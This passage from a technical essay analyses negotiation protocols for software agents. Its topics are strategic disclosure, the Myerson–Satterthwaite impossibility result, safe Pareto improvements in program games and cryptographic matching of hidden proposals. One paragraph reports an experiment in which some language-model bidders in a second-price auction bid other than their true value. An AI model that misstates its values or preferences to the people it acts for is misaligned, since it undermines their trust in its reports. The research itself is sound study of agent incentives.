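If c, b and d are worth 3, 2 and 1 to agent 2, it should deviate whenever π is above one half.

The extra rule that closed the gap in the single-issue proof makes this deviation more attractive, because the rule would eliminate d before the draw. Agent 2 would then lose nothing by trying, since it would end up with b if it guessed wrong.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list stability among their criteria for a protocol, which means that no designer should gain by building an agent that departs from the recommended strategy. They also find that stability can conflict with efficiency. When agents declare how much their goals are worth to them, a strict mechanism is more stable but less efficient than a tolerant one. Mohammad claims an equilibrium for TAU with WAR, and Anbarci's protocol has one when rankings are known, but Li and colleagues do not prove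 that POANCD has one.

### Hiding ties and inventing them

In the earlier example with outcomes p to u, the buyer gains 20 when the seller discloses that q is as good for it as r, but the seller gains nothing. If the seller has even a slight preference for privacy, it will not disclose this, and the agents will stay at r.

A false disclosure can be better for both agents than an honest one. In the weighted-sum example, the agents settled on outcome 12 because agent 1 wasn't allowed to disclose outcome 23, which both preferred. If agent 1 pretended that 23 was as good as 12, agent 2 would pick 23 and both would gain.

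Even when honesty is an agent's best strategy, the agent may not be honest. Albayaydh and Zhao put language models in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. The bidders' values were 40, 65 and 90. When its value was 90, one Llama model bid exactly that in all 30 trials, while another did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models. Any bid in that range would still win and pay 65 against a truthful rival bid of 65, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would behave if lying changed the result.

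### Fighting over the fallback

A post-settlement phase is safe because the agents can fall back on the deal they already have. That fallback also affects how they divide any later gains, so agents that foresee this may bargain harder over the initial agreement.

Suppose that the second phase always raises the agents' total utility to 100 and splits the increase equally. If the initial agreement gives them d₁ and d₂, agent 1 ends with

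d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Agent 1's final utility depends only on the difference between d₁ and d₂. Agent 1 therefore gains as much by making the initial agreement one point worse for agent 2 as by making it one point better for itself.

| Initial agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| (40, 40) | (50, 50) |
| (30, 10) | (60, 40) |

Both agents would prefer (40, 40) to (30, 10) if there were no second phase, but with one, agent 1 prefers (30, 10) because it leads to a final payoff of 60 instead of 50. Agent 2 still prefers (40, 40), so the first phase may take longer or end without a deal. The second phase can therefore leave the agents worse off overall if the harder bargaining causes enough negotiations to fail.

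This incentive is stronger when the second phase looks for improvements that benefit both agents, and this kind of phase can also recover the larger losses. POANCD's second phase doesn't look for such improvements, so the incentive is weaker there.

### Choosing between improvements

Two agents with an initial agreement worth (50, 50) may find two improvements, (90, 55) and (55, 90). Each is Pareto-optimal, and each agent strongly prefers a different one. Suppose that both must name the same improvement at the same moment, or else the initial agreement stands:

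| | Agent 2 names (90, 55) | Agent 2 names (55, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 names (90, 55)** | 90, 55 | 50, 50 |
| **Agent 1 names (55, 90)** | 50, 50 | 55, 90 |

If agent 2 insists on its favourite with probability x, agent 1 expects 90 − 40x from insisting and 50 + 5x from giving way, so it should insist unless x is above 8/9. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists with probability 8/9. They fail to match about 80% of the time, and each gets 54.4 on average, slightly more than the 50 they started with.

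Tossing a coin between the two improvements would give each agent 72.5 on average. But an agent may refuse the toss if it expects to do better by insisting on the improvement it prefers. If agent 1 thinks it has a 60% chance of getting 90 by insisting and will otherwise stay at 50, it expects 74. Agent 2 may think the same about its own chances, although they can't both be right. The toss would also be inefficient if a compromise such as (80, 80) were available, because both agents would prefer the compromise.

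A fairness rule could choose between the two improvements instead, but the Nash solution would need a tie-breaker because the product of the gains is 40 × 5 = 200 for both. The agents can also manipulate the rule. If agent 2 claims that (90, 55) is worth only 51 to it, the product for that improvement falls to 40 and the rule selects (55, 90). If both agents claim that the other's favourite is worth less than 50 to them, neither outcome counts as an improvement.

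Under Raiffa's rule, the initial deal stands unless both agents agree to replace it. This protects them from losses but doesn't determine which improvement they should choose.

A mediator could make the choice. It could also find improvements that neither agent had noticed if both told it their true preferences, but giving them a reason to do so is difficult.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

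*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this cannot be fully achieved even in a very simple negotiation. A seller has one indivisible object that a buyer may want, and they can exchange any amount of money. Each agent's utility is its money plus, if it has the object, the value it places on it. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.

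No bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions without a subsidy from outside:

- Honest reporting is each agent's best reply to honest reporting by the other.
- Whatever its valuation, each agent expects to do at least as well as it would without a trade.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the proof compares the gains from trade with the gains the agents must receive to be honest.

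1. If trade is always efficient, the average gain from it is 1/6.
2. A buyer with a valuation of 0.61 could pretend that it was 0.60. It would then get the object with probability 0.60, on the same expected terms as a buyer with that valuation, but would value it 0.01 more. To keep it honest, the procedure must give it at least 0.006 more than the other buyer.
3. Adding up these increments, a buyer with valuation v must expect at least v²/2, given that even a buyer with valuation 0 must not lose. The average over all buyers is 1/6.
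4. By the same reasoning, the seller must expect at least 1/6 on average.
5. The agents together need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Adding a second phase does not avoid the problem, because the theorem covers equilibria of games with any number of phases. Any equilibrium of a bargaining game produces the same outcomes as a procedure in which the agents honestly report their valuations to a coordinator, which then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. The agents have no reason to lie to the coordinator, because an agent that could gain by lying could also have gained by playing differently in the original game.

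The theorem also applies to the second phase taken separately. In the earlier house sale, the buyer wants to move in a month early and the seller must decide how much to charge for it. The early date is the object being traded, and the signed sale is what the parties keep if they don't trade. If neither knows what the date is worth to the other, and the theorem's assumptions hold, no procedure can guarantee that they change the date whenever this would benefit both.

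The unavoidable loss may be modest. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure for valuations between 0 and 1 leads to trade whenever the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, both agents name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with valuation 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with valuation 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Only 56% of worthwhile trades take place, but they include the most valuable ones and provide 84% of the possible gain.

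The impossibility result also depends on its assumptions. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing then meets all three conditions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is the object's value plus money, and find that efficient trade is possible if the agents' utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information.

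### Deals without payments

The proof requires gains to be measured in money, because it adds the agents' gains together and compares the sum with the total gain from trade. It can apply to a POANCD negotiation if one of the issues is a finely divided price, but it does not apply directly when the agents only rank outcomes.

Without payments, some rules are Pareto-optimal and give neither agent a reason to lie. If there are no ties, one such rule is for a mediator always to choose agent 1's favourite outcome, but agent 2 might then do worse than with the initial agreement. If the mediator instead chooses agent 1's favourite among the outcomes that agent 2 says are at least as good as the initial agreement, agent 2 can gain by lying. Starting from (50, 50), agent 2 can falsely say that (90, 55) is worse for it, and the mediator will choose (55, 90), which gives agent 2 90 instead of 55.

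The problem is general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Albayaydh and Zhao cite, shows that when three or more outcomes are possible, any reasonable rule gives some agent a reason to lie under some preferences, unless one agent dictates the result. A rule can avoid this if the agents' preferences are restricted. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* considers mediators that are efficient, leave neither party worse off than without a deal and make honesty each party's best strategy. It finds that such a mediator exists if and only if the preferences satisfy a condition called quid pro quo, which concerns how the parties value compromises. *Marginal Mechanisms For Balanced Exchange* (2025) likewise finds that when agents exchange bundles of indivisible goods, a mechanism with all three properties exists only for a restricted class of preferences.

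Stricter notions of efficiency create further difficulties. In *Efficient compromising* (2009), two agents know that they rank three options in opposite orders, but neither knows how much the other likes the middle option. The middle option is efficient whenever its weighted total utility is higher than that of either agent's favourite. No rule can always make the efficient choice and also give both agents a reason to report truthfully, even though the agents may not walk away. But all three options are Pareto-optimal in POANCD's sense, so this result concerns the size of the agents' gains and doesn't rule out a Pareto-optimal agreement.

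A right to walk away can also make outcomes less efficient when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, study two agents that make a joint decision in every period, can't pay each other and privately learn which action they favour. If either can refuse after seeing the decision, outcomes fall short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the agents are.

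### Renegotiation between programs

Software agents may be able to make commitments that people can't. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and the programs can read each other's code before acting. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the programs that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs would have done.

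For example, two players might each submit a program to choose one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. This may happen if player 1 submits a program that accepts only slot 1, expecting player 2 to give way, and player 2 does the same with slot 2.

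A renegotiating program has a default program inside it and works in two stages, much like an initial agreement and an improvement phase:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it uses its default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up which improvement, if any, each program would accept in place of that result.
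4. If both name the same one, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they stick to the default result.

If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player expects to do at least as well with a renegotiating version of its program as with the original. The main assumption is that the other program won't punish willingness to renegotiate, meaning that when the two don't agree on an improvement, it must treat the renegotiating version exactly as it would have treated the original.

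The players still have to name the same improvement, so the selection problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that accepts enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest utility that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

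A player can safely add outcomes up to this level because they are no worse for it than the result it would otherwise get, and they give the other player no more than that player's own minimum. The other player therefore has little reason to hold out for these outcomes instead of accepting one that is better for the first player.

In the example with (90, 55) and (55, 90), each agent is guaranteed at least 55, which is 5 more than the initial agreement gives them but far below the 72.5 they would average by tossing a coin to choose between the two improvements. The agents could average (55, 55) with a lottery that picks each improvement with probability 1/9 and otherwise keeps the initial agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because agents may have beliefs that stop them from going beyond the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

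These results assume that both players know all the payoffs and can read each other's code accurately. They also compare a program with a version of itself that renegotiates, while the player's beliefs about the other program stay fixed. They don't show that designers would choose defaults as moderate as before if they knew the programs would repair any clash. A designer might submit a tougher default because a clash would do less harm, which is the fallback problem again.

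*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids the need for players to agree on what would have happened by default. The players commit to a new game with the same strategic structure, in which every result is at least as good for both as the corresponding result in the original game. They should then play it the same way, so the change benefits them whoever would have won the original game.

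Their example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, but this is always worse for it than swerving, so it never does. The new game raises each utility v to 0.5v + 2.5:

| Choices | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

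Choices in the new game are only signals that determine what the players have promised to do in the old one. For example, if player 1 signals "dare" and player 2 signals "swerve", player 1 dares and player 2 concedes, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Player 1 then pays player 2 an amount worth 3, so they end with 5 and 3.

This method wouldn't help agents choose between (90, 55) and (55, 90) if they could rely only on their own resources. Both outcomes are already Pareto-optimal, so neither can change without hurting an agent. The rescaling has to keep utilities of 55 and 90 fixed for each agent, and a straight-line rescaling with two fixed points changes nothing, so the mismatches stay at (50, 50). Payments between the agents don't help either, since both outcomes already have the highest possible total utility.

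An outside party could help by buying a financial contract from the players, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose. The contract's value depends on the signals, much like insurance. Such contracts make safe improvements possible in almost any game where total utility differs between outcomes, as it does here. In their experiments on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, made safe improvements more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. All of these methods require binding commitments and players who know the payoffs, whereas POANCD is for agents whose preferences are private.

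### What each phase reveals

POANCD's agents don't see each other's proposals, but they can infer something from which nodes open. In the single-issue example with outcomes p to u, the buyer proposes p, q and r, and only r opens, in round 3. If the seller is honest, the buyer can conclude that the seller has proposed r and two of s, t and u, and likes these three at least as much as p and q. The buyer doesn't learn which two, or in what order. Under MiCRO, the buyer would have seen the seller propose u and then t.

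The second phase reveals more precise information. When the seller discloses q, the buyer learns that the seller finds q and r equally good or can't compare them. If the buyer then picks q, the seller learns that the buyer likes q at least as much as r. An agent whose preferences leave many outcomes incomparable may have to disclose a long list. The information revealed matters most when the same agents will negotiate again, because either could then use it to demand more.

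Mohammad proposes a score that combines the utility an agent gains over no deal with a privacy measure, which falls as the negotiation reveals more about the agent's preferences. By that standard, an agent could reasonably refuse a small improvement that required a large disclosure. Programs that read each other's code are an extreme case of disclosure, since the code may reveal an agent's whole strategy.

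### Who matches the hidden proposals

Li and colleagues keep proposals hidden but don't say who compares them. Some party or procedure has to detect when both agents have proposed the same node, possibly in different rounds.

A trusted server could do this, but it would see every proposal and so learn much of both agents' rankings. The agents would have to trust it not to leak those rankings or announce false matches. Mohammad prefers protocols without a mediator because they don't need a trusted third party.

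If the agents sent their proposals directly to each other, they wouldn't need a server, but each would see the other's order. An agent that waited for the other's message could also choose its own proposal in response. A commit-and-reveal scheme can prevent that second problem. Each agent first sends a code computed from its proposal and a secret random number. Once both codes have arrived, the agents reveal their proposals and numbers, and each can check that the other hasn't changed its proposal. Albayaydh and Zhao specify such a scheme for sealed bids, with a proxy that checks messages before passing them on. But the agents still see each other's orders after the reveal, and a proxy that reads the messages is a third party they must trust.

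The random numbers are necessary because there may be so few nodes to propose that an agent could otherwise compute the code for every node and see which one matched. They also make two codes for the same node look different, so the agents can't find matches by comparing codes.

Private set intersection, an established cryptographic technique, comes closer to what POANCD needs. It lets two parties find the items that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. The agents could run it after each round on the nodes they had proposed so far. Each agent would also need to prove that it had added exactly one node to its list and removed none. Otherwise, an agent could enter every node and discover the other's entire list. Even with these checks, the cryptography can enforce only the rules about proposals. Agent 2 could still propose c, d and b in that order, since each move is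 legal.
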